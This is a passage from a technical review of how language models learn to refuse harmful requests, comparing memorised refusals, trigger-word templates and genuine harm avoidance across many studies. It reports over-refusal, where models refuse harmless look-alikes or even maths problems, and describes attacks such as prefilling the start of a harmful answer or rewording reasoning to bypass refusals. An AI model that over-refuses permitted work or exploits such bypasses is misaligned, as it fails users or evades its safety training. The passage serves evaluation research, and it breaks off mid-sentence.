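| A chat model's ordinary answers | 46.5% → 63.8% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 37.7% → 68.7% |
| NEST | 28.8% → 58.7% | 10.5% → 70.1% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

The NEST models gave the fewest harmful answers at both stages. Because they started out safer, their lower final rates do not always mean they retained more of their training. On Qwen2.5, the rate of harmful answers rose by 30 points with NEST and by 26 with stock refusals. The rise was clearly smaller with NEST only on Llama-3, at 26 points compared with 38.

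Fine-tuning on school mathematics gave a similar result for Llama-3. The model trained on fixed refusals refused 60.6% of AdvBench requests before fine-tuning and 16.2% after, while the NEST model's refusal rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2%.

Results on XSTest are more relevant to the distinction between templates and harm avoidance. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about killing a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts. Llama-3 trained on fixed refusals refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones. With NEST, the figures were 9.6% and 75.5%. The two models therefore distinguished harmful requests from look-alikes about equally well. The first model's stock wording alone did not make its refusals templates in the sense defined above, because that definition also covers what triggers a refusal.

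Zhang and colleagues tested only open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Safety answers that were more probable under the original model tended to last longer, but the researchers do not treat this probability as the cause. The correlations were 0.49 to 0.67 within each setting but only 0.28 across all settings. The researchers also warn that an explanation can reveal a hazard that a short refusal would not mention. By a strict standard for usable harmful detail, 5.2% of NEST answers failed, compared with 4.0% of fixed refusals.

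### Harmless phrases that become triggers

Other experiments do find refusals that depend on harmless wording. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace over-refusal to harmless phrases in harmful training requests. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training a model to refuse that request links refusal to the whole prompt, including those phrases, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

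To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove only the harm. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from the cabinet legally and securely. They kept only the rewrites that GPT-4o did not refuse. Each one is harmless but resembles a training prompt, so it directly tests the last row of the prediction table. GPT-4o then reworded the triggers at three levels, each dropping more of the content.

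They tested these prompts on a version of Llama-3 with its safety training removed, before and after fine-tuning it to refuse. The fine-tuning loss weights harmful examples by α and harmless examples by 1 − α. The table gives refusal rates.

| Harmless prompt | Before fine-tuning | Harmful examples only (α = 1) | Harmless examples included (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompt with the harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
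| Reworded with the same content | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Much of the content dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

With α = 1, the model trained only on refusals and, as expected, refused almost everything. In the last column, rewording a trigger without changing its content barely affected the refusal rate, so the model was not relying on exact wording. The rate fell as the content moved further from the training prompt, which is consistent with a template based on topics and actions. Xue and colleagues found the same pattern in the internal representations of another fine-tuned model, where the harmless prompts it refused were closer to the triggers than the harmless prompts it answered.

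However, triggers cannot explain all the refusals. The main experiment used about 22,000 general instructions as the harmless examples, and the resulting Llama-3 model refused 96% of school maths problems, which have very little in common with harmful requests. The model may have learned a general tendency to refuse, as in the extreme case from *Safety Offset Learning*, where the same fixed refusal followed every harmless instruction.

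Replacing the general instructions with only 248 harmless prompts built from the triggers cut refusals of maths problems to 1% and refusals of a difficult set of harmless look-alikes from 99.9% to 59.2%. It also raised harmful answers on SORRY-Bench from 1.4% to 8.0%. The model still refused most of the difficult look-alikes, so training on matched harmless prompts weakened the template without removing it. These rates come from searching answers for refusal phrases, which misses refusals worded in unusual ways.

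The form of the answers can also strengthen a template. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split safety answers into a stock refusal and an explanation of the problem. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples, varying the answers but not the prompts. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Answers in the safety data | AdvBench requests answered | XSTest look-alikes answered |
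|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 2% | 39% |
| Stock refusal alone | 3% | 48% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then explanation | 2% | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 2% | 44% |
| Explanation alone | 2% | 71% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 4% | 80% |

All six models were almost equally safe on harmful requests, so a test without look-alikes would have missed the differences between them. Most surprisingly, the polite opening caused nearly as much over-refusal as the stock refusal did, even though it contains no refusal. Any fixed opening seems to encourage the model to rely on surface features, and explanations that refer to the particular request discourage this.

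In a further experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to answers whose prompts contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256, and left the other answers as explanations. They then asked the model 50 harmless questions containing that word. The share it answered fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot", from 64% to 52% for "steal", from 80% to 70% for "drug" and from 82% to 76% for "kill", a difference of only three questions. For "money" it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the refusal accompanied any of the other words, so most of that drop had another cause. Because the prompts never changed, the experiment is good causal evidence that a model can learn to associate a word with refusing.

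Kim and Kim's results are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding on XSTest that fixed refusals caused no more over-refusal than explanations. Zhang and colleagues used nine harmless examples for every harmful one, whereas Kim and Kim used four, and a larger share of harmless examples may prevent a template from forming. Kim and Kim also counted partial or overly cautious answers as failures. Varying the proportion of harmless examples while keeping the scoring the same would show which difference matters.

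### The first few tokens

Most of a stock refusal's effect comes from its opening words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens in an answer. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

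Qi and colleagues then took the pretrained version of the model, without any safety training, and began its answers with the words "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the pretrained Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to help, and a model can learn this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore greatly reduce harmful answers just by making such openings more likely.

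When Qi and colleagues instead supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50%.

Training that changes only the first few tokens does not necessarily create a template. A model could detect harm reliably, with this affecting only its opening words. Such a model would pass every test in the prediction table but might still continue a harmful answer that someone else had started. Not all training methods have such a shallow effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version, measuring how strongly each made the tokens of unsafe answers less likely. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average effect was 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with the standard one.

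### Refusals from before safety training

The definitions also have to cover models that refuse without safety training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three pretrained models and their chat versions. The pretrained models refused 48% of them on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

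Chatbot conversations in the pretraining text could explain this for newer models. But LLaMA 1, one of the three, was trained on text collected before ChatGPT's release, and it also refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia 12B, also trained on older text, refused 13%. When its prompt began with a description of a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals were claims that it did not understand or could not help. The exact rates therefore depend heavily on the prompt.

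*Base LLMs Refuse Too* corrects the claim in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that pretrained models do not refuse harmful requests. The 2024 paper made this claim despite identifying a pattern of internal activity that controls refusal in chat models and finding the same pattern in pretrained models when they read harmful prompts.

A refusal that exists before safety training can't be a memorised refusal from the safety data, because removing every safety example would leave it in place. It could be a template or harm avoidance that the model learned from general text, and the only way to tell which is to test the model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and on other kinds of harm. An auditor who attributes all of a chat model's refusals to its safety data will overestimate the effect of that data. In Kissane and colleagues' test, the chat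 model's refusal rate was 90%, of which further training added 42 percentage points. Comparing models trained with and without a safety example avoids this overestimate, since both start from the same pretrained model.

### Near-identical examples and narrow training data

Suppose again that the safety data contains fifty requests that all use the same jailbreak wording. Leaving out one of them would hardly affect whether the model refuses it, but this case still fits the definition of a memorised refusal, which includes near copies.

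The model has also learned a template if it refuses a harmless request for a poem inside the same jailbreak wording. If it refuses only the fifty requests and slight rewordings of them, it has memorised a family of prompts. There is no sharp boundary between the two. In Xue and colleagues' experiment with α = 0.2, refusals fell gradually from 71% to 45% as the prompts became less like the training data, so any cut-off for a "near copy" would be a matter of choice.

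Training on narrow data can also affect behaviour more broadly. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Mistral-7B that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned copies on 500 general examples and 500 safety examples that all concerned either harassment or illegal acts. They removed harassment examples that also involved weapons and illegal-act examples that also involved misinformation, so they could test the models on kinds of harm absent from the data.

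All the narrowly trained models became much safer, both in general and on the kinds of harm held out of training. Even the least improved model's rate of harmful answers was about 56 percentage points lower than the original model's. Memorising particular prompts, or learning a refusal template tied to words about harassment, would not easily produce such a broad improvement.

But the safety test consisted of harmful requests, so a model that had become more inclined to refuse anything would also have improved. The general examples in the training data make blanket refusal less likely. The models also agreed or disagreed with statements about ethics in ways that mostly matched the principles behind their training, which they could not have done by refusing every question. Showing that their safe answers depended on whether a request was harmful would still require testing them on harmless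 requests that resemble harmful ones. The experiment therefore supports the harm-avoidance prediction in the fourth row of the prediction table but does not test the one in the fifth.

### Correct refusals for the wrong reason

A model can refuse a harmful request for reasons unrelated to harm. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model that refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa before any tuning for that language. A judge rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. It wrote Hausa so badly that it could hardly have produced a harmful answer. Memorised refusals, refusal templates and harm avoidance do not explain this result, and improving the model's Hausa could make it less safe. Tests on harmless prompts revealed the problem, which the refusal rate alone would not have shown.

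Models can also refuse because they lack knowledge. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked for something the model could not know, another asked for something unsafe, and each had an answerable counterpart. They measured how a model's internal activity changed between each refused prompt and its counterpart. In six models, the changes for the two types of refusal had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at their closest, where 1 would mean the same direction.

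Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism starts the refusal, while later layers distinguish the reasons for it. A model might therefore refuse a question about an obscure poison mainly because it knows nothing about it. The refusal would look like harm avoidance until a better-informed version of the model answered the question.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a similar mismatch in the other direction, in which models refused prompts they had represented as harmless. They examined three chat models' internal activity at the end of the user's request and again after the formatting tokens that follow it. For harmless prompts that a model went on to refuse, the activity resembled that for other harmless prompts at the end of the request, but resembled that for refused harmful prompts after the formatting tokens.

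Some correct refusals of harmful requests depended on formatting tokens, which carried no information about the requests themselves. When Zhao and colleagues left these tokens out, Llama-3's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, and the other two models' rates fell by 15 to 17 percentage points.

Under the definitions, a refusal counts as harm avoidance only if it changes with the harm, so a single correct refusal is not enough to show harm avoidance. A tester has to vary the harm, the wording and sometimes the formatting. Examining a model's internal activity cannot replace these tests, because a model can represent harm without acting on it. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier trained on Llama-3's internal activity could separate harmful from harmless prompts with about 99.7% accuracy, whether the model had been trained on fixed refusals, on NEST answers or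 on no safety data at all. The classifier may also have been detecting differences in style, since the two groups of prompts came from different datasets.

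## Testing harm avoidance in open-ended answers

To find out whether a model avoids harm or only repeats a refusal, a tester has to give it new prompts and decide whether each answer is safe. This is difficult because many answers can be safe, and the model may answer differently next time.

### What counts as a safe answer

Whether an answer refuses and whether it gives harmful help are separate questions. The invented answers below all respond to someone who wants to get into a neighbour's house.

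| | Refuses | Does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful help | "I can't help with that." | Explains the law on trespass and suggests phoning the neighbour |
| Harmful help | "I can't help with that", followed by instructions | Instructions |

Counting refusals gets two of these four answers wrong. It also penalises models trained to be safe without refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, describes training based on whether the output is safe rather than whether the model refused. Compared with refusal training, this method maintained or improved safety in every harm category and made the answers more helpful.

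People also disagree about such answers. In a multilingual testing exercise reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), annotators could differ over how to label some acceptable answers that never refused, but pointed out that an activity was illegal and suggested a legal alternative.

Written rules reduce this problem within a study but not between studies. If a model declines a request and then gives general advice with no usable detail, the rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) would probably count this as a refusal, because the answer contains nothing harmful. The rules in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) would not, because the model still addressed the request. Refusal rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

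### Phrase matching, model judges and rubrics

The scoring method that needs the least computation is to search answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *PL-Guard* (2026) notes that phrase matching always gives the same result for the same answer, but can misclassify caveats and hedged answers as partial refusals. The usual alternative is a model judge, either a general language model with scoring instructions or a classifier built for the purpose.

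Model judges can be good at recognising refusals. The judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) matched human labels on 95 of 100 answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86.

Recognising harmful help is harder. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote a rubric for this purpose. A model judge decides whether the answer refuses (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1. The final score is

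$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

An answer that isn't a refusal and is rated 0.75 for specificity and 0.25 for convincingness scores 0.5. A vague or incoherent answer scores close to 0 even if it isn't a refusal.

Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods against the median rating of five people on 1,361 answers produced with 17 kinds of jailbreak. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the jailbreaks by harmfulness matched the human ranking, from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order).

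| Scoring method | Average overestimate of harm | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| Model judge asked only about refusal | 0.35 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The judge that looked only for refusals did almost as badly as phrase matching, so what the judge was asked mattered more than the use of a language model. Many jailbroken answers contained neither a refusal nor any useful information, partly because jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. The gap between checking for refusals and checking for useful information would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts.

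*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found a similar contrast between two model judges that scored answers from 21 open models. The judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B on one test, the rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. Rates this low leave little room for variation between models, which may partly explain the lower correlation. The judges disagreed mainly about answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning at the start.

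One of the researchers then checked 50 answers that the two judges had labelled differently, and reportedly agreed with one judge on 47 and the other on 41. These figures can't both refer to the disputed labels, because they add up to more than 50. They may come from a simpler division into safe and unsafe.

A judge's agreement on a standard test may not carry over to a new one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that many judges performed close to chance when the type of attack or the model under test changed. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with their own assumptions. Feng, Zang and colleagues showed that judges can also mistake refusal wording for evidence that an answer is harmless. A tester comparing two versions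 of a model should therefore check the judge's verdicts by hand on answers from both, especially if one version was trained to refuse and the other to explain.

### Estimating a refusal rate

Because a model's answers vary, its behaviour on a prompt is best described by a rate. If *k* out of *n* sampled answers are refusals, the estimated rate and its standard error are

$$\hat p=\frac{k}{n},\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

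With 16 refusals in 20 samples, the estimated refusal rate is 80% and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20), or about 9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%. If two models each refuse about 80% of the time in 20 samples, the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 13 points. Reducing the standard error of a single rate to 2 points would take 400 samples.

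Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often the result changes, using four open models and 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperature settings (which control how random its word choices are) and five random seeds. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single answer matched the prompt's most common label 92.5% of the time. Copyright requests were the least stable, probably because it is less clear whether they are harmful.

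Some of this variation comes from the judge. Two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers they both labelled, with a kappa of 0.62. More samples reduce random variation but don't correct a judge's consistent errors.

The standard error formula fails when all the answers get the same label, since it then gives zero. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *N* independent samples is

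$$(1-p)^N$$

A prompt with a 2% failure rate would pass a five-sample test 90% of the time, but a 150-sample test only 5% of the time. If 20 out of 20 answers are safe, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared 5 and 150 sampled answers per prompt on 5,694 prompts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the overall rate of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. A few samples per prompt are therefore enough to estimate an average over a large test, but not to establish that a model reliably refuses a particular prompt. Some of the additional failures may be judging errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in a thousand would flag at least one of 150 answers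 for about 14% of prompts whose answers were all safe.

When a model reasons before answering, answers that follow the same reasoning are not independent. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated five reasoning texts for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each text. Answers varied much less when the reasoning was fixed. If the reasoning completely determined whether the model refused, the 25 answers to each prompt would amount to five independent samples. At a refusal rate of 80%, the standard error would be 18 percentage points instead of 8. Testers should therefore have the model generate new reasoning for every answer.

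### Harms left out of the training data

In a held-out-category test, researchers remove one kind of harm from the safety data, train the model on the rest, and test it on the missing kind. Del Pinal and colleagues ran this type of test with harassment and illegal acts, as described earlier.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) show that tests without harmless prompts can give misleading results. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse about 40,000 requests for political manipulation, then tested it on three general collections of harmful requests.

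| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful political requests refused | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe answers on the three general tests | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 2.0% | 74.0% |

The safety gain in the second row is unlikely to come from memorised refusals, since the training prompts were all political. It could reflect strong generalisation from politics to other harms, but the model also refused 185 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, up from 5. López-Ávila and colleagues conclude that the gain can't be separated from the rise in false refusals.

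A fair held-out-category test would include harmless examples in training and report refusals of harmless look-alikes from the missing category.

### Pairs of harmful and harmless prompts

Paired tests measure both kinds of error on closely matched prompts. A simple summary is the difference between the refusal rates:

$$D=R_{\text{harmful}}-R_{\text{harmless}}$$

A model that only applies a refusal template has a *D* near 0 when both prompts contain the template's trigger, while a model that refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one has a *D* of 1. When each prompt has one answer, *D* is the lowest possible share of pairs in which the model refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one. For models that direct people to help without refusing, *D* needs a safety score in place of the refusal rate on harmful prompts.

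Over-refusal and harmful compliance need to be measured separately, because their correlation was only −0.03 across the models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in a large test but still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had rates of 0.8% and 0.2%.

XSTest covers many topics with a few hundred prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues built a more detailed test within one topic. The model should refuse requests for political manipulation but answer factual questions about the same subject. They used a program to write a harmful paraphrase and a harmless counterpart of each harmful prompt. The test contained 1,539 prompts of each kind, written from a separate, earlier set of political prompts. They compared versions of the model trained with and without about 5,000 of the harmless counterparts to its own training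 prompts.

| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without harmless counterparts | 91.9% | 32.9% | 0.59 |
| With harmless counterparts | 87.7% | 4.2% | 0.84 |

The harmless counterparts removed most of the false refusals but lowered the score on harmful prompts by about four points. Shared political vocabulary alone can't explain a *D* of 0.84, so the model has learned a distinction within the topic, although it could be relying on words typical of persuasion instead of the user's purpose.

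The same kind of program generated the training and test pairs, so the model may also have learned patterns in that program's output. López-Ávila and colleagues had not completed a full check for near copies between the two sets. Human-written pairs in a different style would be a stronger test. Models can refuse a request but comply when it is reworded, so each prompt should also appear in several wordings.

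### Explanations without refusals

Kim and Kim tested whether a model can be safe without learning any refusal phrases. They also varied the position of the refusal and repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B. The last column covers MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests.

| Answers in the safety data | Look-alikes answered, Llama | Look-alikes answered, Mistral | Harmful requests answered, Mistral |
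|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal at the start | 39% | 49% | 0% |
| Stock refusal in the middle | 58% | 57% | 2% |
| Stock refusal at the end | 60% | 60% | 2% |
| Explanation alone | 71% | 75% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 80% | 83% | 8% |

Moving the stock refusal away from the start of the answer removed part of the over-refusal, which supports the idea that fixed openings encourage templates. Training on explanations alone reduced over-refusal further but made models slightly less safe on this test. On four tests with jailbreaks, these models were about as safe as those trained with the stock refusal. Phrase matching could have hidden this result, because it might have counted safe explanations without a refusal as compliance.

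Kim and Kim also examined which words in the XSTest look-alikes most affected the Llama model's choice of first token. After training with stock refusals, the most influential word was a risky-sounding one in 48 of 79 prompts. After training on explanations alone, it was never a risky-sounding one, and in 78 prompts the model relied on a meaningful part of the request. The researchers classified the words by hand, so the exact counts depend on their judgement.

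In a further experiment without fine-tuning, Kim and Kim gave pretrained models five example conversations in the prompt, two of them about safety. Llama answered 81% of the look-alikes when the safety examples contained only explanations and 52% when they also contained stock refusals. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so memorised safety data can't account for the difference. A stock refusal can influence a model by setting a pattern to follow.

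### Training on reasons and representations

Some methods train a model on the reasons for a safe answer. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, is an early example. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, it first fine-tunes a model to recall written safety policies and reason about them, then uses reinforcement learning with a judge that takes safety into account.

A refusal alone can't show whether safety training worked. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) compares models trained on direct refusals with models trained on safety rules or example cases. In its published example, all the trained models refused the same harmful request, but only those trained on rules or cases gave reasons.

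A model's written reasons may not reflect an understanding of harm either. For one harmful prompt, Yamaguchi and colleagues started a model's reasoning with different opening sentences. Two sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average harm scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on the StrongREJECT scale. That model had learned to reason by imitating a larger model and had no documented safety training of its own. GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with deliberative alignment, settled on an outcome more gradually.

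Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAPO* that the amount of safety reasoning should match the complexity of the request. They treat a prompt as an equal mixture of one harmful idea and *k* harmless ones, so the harmful idea makes up 1/(*k* + 1) of it. Under this simplification, the number of safety reasoning steps has to grow at least in proportion to *k* for the model to refuse.

Their measurements on Qwen-3-1.7B fit this idea. On the simplest of three levels of harmful prompts, safety made up 55% of the reasoning when the model refused and 27% when it complied. On the most complex level, the figures fell to 25% and 6%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 9% to 58%. But the model may write more about safety because it is already going to refuse.

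RAPO trains models to begin with a safety analysis and rewards analyses that are detailed enough for the prompt but not needlessly long. For one model, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, fell from 68.7% to 5.6%. RAPO also rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so this drop can't be attributed to better reasoning alone.

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) trained models' internal activity instead of their answers. It used 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions, sorted into categories such as care, harm and betrayal. The method, ReSO, makes a model's activity for two actions more similar if people judged them similarly. For comparison, the same models were trained with DPO to state the human verdicts. The table gives the share of successful attacks on HarmBench,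 a test of harmful requests.

| Model | Before | After DPO | After ReSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 37.6% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.5% | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.0% | 21.3% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 6.0% | 1.3% |

DPO taught the models to give the right moral verdicts but made them easier to attack. The DPO examples were questions about conduct rather than harmful requests with safe answers, so this result isn't a comparison with ordinary safety training.

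ReSO's results are relevant to memorisation because its training contained no refusals to memorise. When Li and colleagues shuffled the judgements among the actions, Qwen3-8B's attack rate fell by 2.3 points instead of 11.5, so most of the improvement depended on the judgements being correct. But the models could already refuse before this training, and ReSO may have made their refusals easier to trigger. On XSTest, the three Qwen models refused more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, and their combined scores fell by 0.4 to 4.6 points.

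The best evidence that ReSO helps models distinguish harmful from harmless prompts comes from gpt-oss-20b, which originally refused many harmless prompts. ReSO raised its XSTest score from 54.4 to 89.0 and reduced successful attacks.

### Contaminated safety tests

All these tests depend on the model not having trained on their prompts. Contamination occurs when test prompts, or close variants, enter the training data. Safety tests are especially prone to contamination because developers often build both tests and training sets from the same public collections. For example, about 10% of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts come from AdvBench, so training on AdvBench also contaminates part of StrongREJECT.

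Near copies within a benchmark can also let a model pass test prompts with memorised refusals. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask for instructions for making a bomb. If a developer divided AdvBench at random into training and test prompts, both parts would almost certainly contain some of these. Keeping similar prompts in the same part prevents this overlap.

Paired prompts don't rule out memorisation. A model trained on both prompts in a pair can memorise a refusal for one and a helpful answer for the other, and so score perfectly on that pair without recognising the difference in harm.

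The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists several countermeasures. Test authors can encrypt their files or add a canary string, a distinctive marker that lets developers find and remove the test from their training data. Researchers can also search for overlaps between the test and the training data afterwards, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a finding of no matches holds only for the method and access used. Outsiders without access to the data would have to rely on membership attacks, and attacks that use only generated text provide weak evidence.

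Another approach is to generate new prompts for each evaluation. *RefusalBench* (2025) does this for questions that a model should decline because the supplied evidence is faulty. A fixed test stays valid only while models train on little of it. Newly generated items avoid this problem, but they can still resemble training data if developers use the same generator to produce that data.

*SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) applied regeneration to safety tests for models that read both text and images. Its program rewrites the text, alters or replaces the image, and checks that the meaning is unchanged. On the MLLMGuard test, GPT-4o's rate of fully acceptable answers fell from 40.4% to 24.7%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 56.4% to 51.9%. These drops don't measure contamination, because some changes, such as misspellings and mixed languages, also make the prompts harder.

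A tester could separate the two effects by applying the same rewriting to a private test that the model can't have trained on. Suppose rewriting lowers the rate of safe answers by 15 points on the public test and by 10 points on a private test of similar difficulty. The 10-point drop is an estimate of the effect of harder prompts, and the remaining 5 points or so may come from memorised prompts. With 250 prompts in each version of each test and rates near 80%, the standard error of that 5-point estimate could be as high as about 5 points, so a convincing result would need much larger tests.

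## Whether membership scores can separate the two

Testing whether a model avoids harm takes new prompts, many sampled answers and a reliable judge. A membership score needs only a prompt and its training answer, so it would be a convenient shortcut if it could reveal which refusals a model has memorised. The reasoning behind the shortcut has four steps:

1. A membership score measures how far the model's behaviour on an example depends on having trained on it.
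2. A memorised refusal therefore gets a high score.
3. A refusal with a low score must come from something general that the model has learned about harm.
4. Although the tester calculates the score on one fixed answer, the conclusion also holds for the answers that the model writes itself.

There is a good case for each step, but none holds for safety data in general. No published study appears to have tested the argument directly, by running a shadow-model attack on the refusal data of a model that writes free-form answers. Hughes and colleagues came close, but they attacked safety classifiers. Feng and colleagues attacked preference data that contained no safety pairs. Most of the evidence therefore comes from news articles, encyclopedia passages and general questions.

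### What a membership score measures

LiRA and the definition of counterfactual memorisation both compare models trained with and without an example. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) describes a score based on a single reference model as an approximation of counterfactual memorisation. Removing duplicates from the training data reduced this score's AUC only from 0.88 to 0.87, but reduced the AUC of zlib from 0.76 to 0.67. *f-INE* (2025) similarly defines a training example's influence by how easily a tester can distinguish the results of training with it from the results of training without it.

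The comparison goes wrong if the target trained on a near copy of the example and the shadow models did not. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested this with 200 news articles that other outlets had republished in slightly different form. They fine-tuned 128 copies of a model with 2.8 billion parameters and set LiRA's threshold to flag 1% of non-members. When a model had trained on the republished versions but not on the article itself, LiRA flagged the article 99.7% of the time. For articles without near copies, the false alarm rate stayed close to 1%.

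Liu, Liu and colleagues removed the most similar versions of the articles from the training data and trained again, but the less similar versions that remained still caused false alarms for 92% to 99% of articles, at a threshold meant to allow 5%. A stricter threshold brought the rate down to 5%, but the test then detected none of the members that had no near copies in the training data, down from 34%.

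This error matters less for refusals than for copyright, because the definition of a memorised refusal includes near copies. A high score on a request that the developer never used may correctly indicate that the model memorised a close variant of that request. But the score may also be high only because of the wording of the answer, as in the earlier helpline example.

### Memorised refusals with low scores

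A memorised refusal is most likely to get a high membership score if its training example is the only one of its kind. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a small language model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Training on a unique record lowered the model's loss on that record by 1.41 on average, about nine times the effect of the next most influential record. A refusal of a request that uses a rare slang name for a poison would probably behave like these unique records.

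The collection also contained 100 groups of five records with the same question and answers that differed only in one word or part of a word. These near copies lowered the score, and the average effect of training on a record was only 0.50. However, they strengthened memorisation, and the models reproduced their answers with an average overlap of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for unique records.

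Near copies of an example can make its membership score too high if only the target model trained on them, or too low if the shadow models trained on them too.

Language models seem to keep some trace of exact wording even when they have also trained on near copies. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 either to classify a set of news texts or to predict the words in the same texts, and always included paraphrases of each text in the training data. Membership of the exact text was almost undetectable in the classifier (AUC 0.53) and perfectly detectable in the language model (AUC 1.00). For the republished articles, the AUC was 0.75. However, those texts were long and varied, and a stock refusal has very little distinctive wording to leave a trace.

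The stock refusal in the earlier LiRA example had a likelihood ratio of 1.08. With a more uniform safety set, any model that has trained on a few hundred of the examples may predict the answer almost perfectly. Suppose that the IN and OUT means are both 0.02, both standard deviations are 0.01, and the target's loss is 0.015. Then

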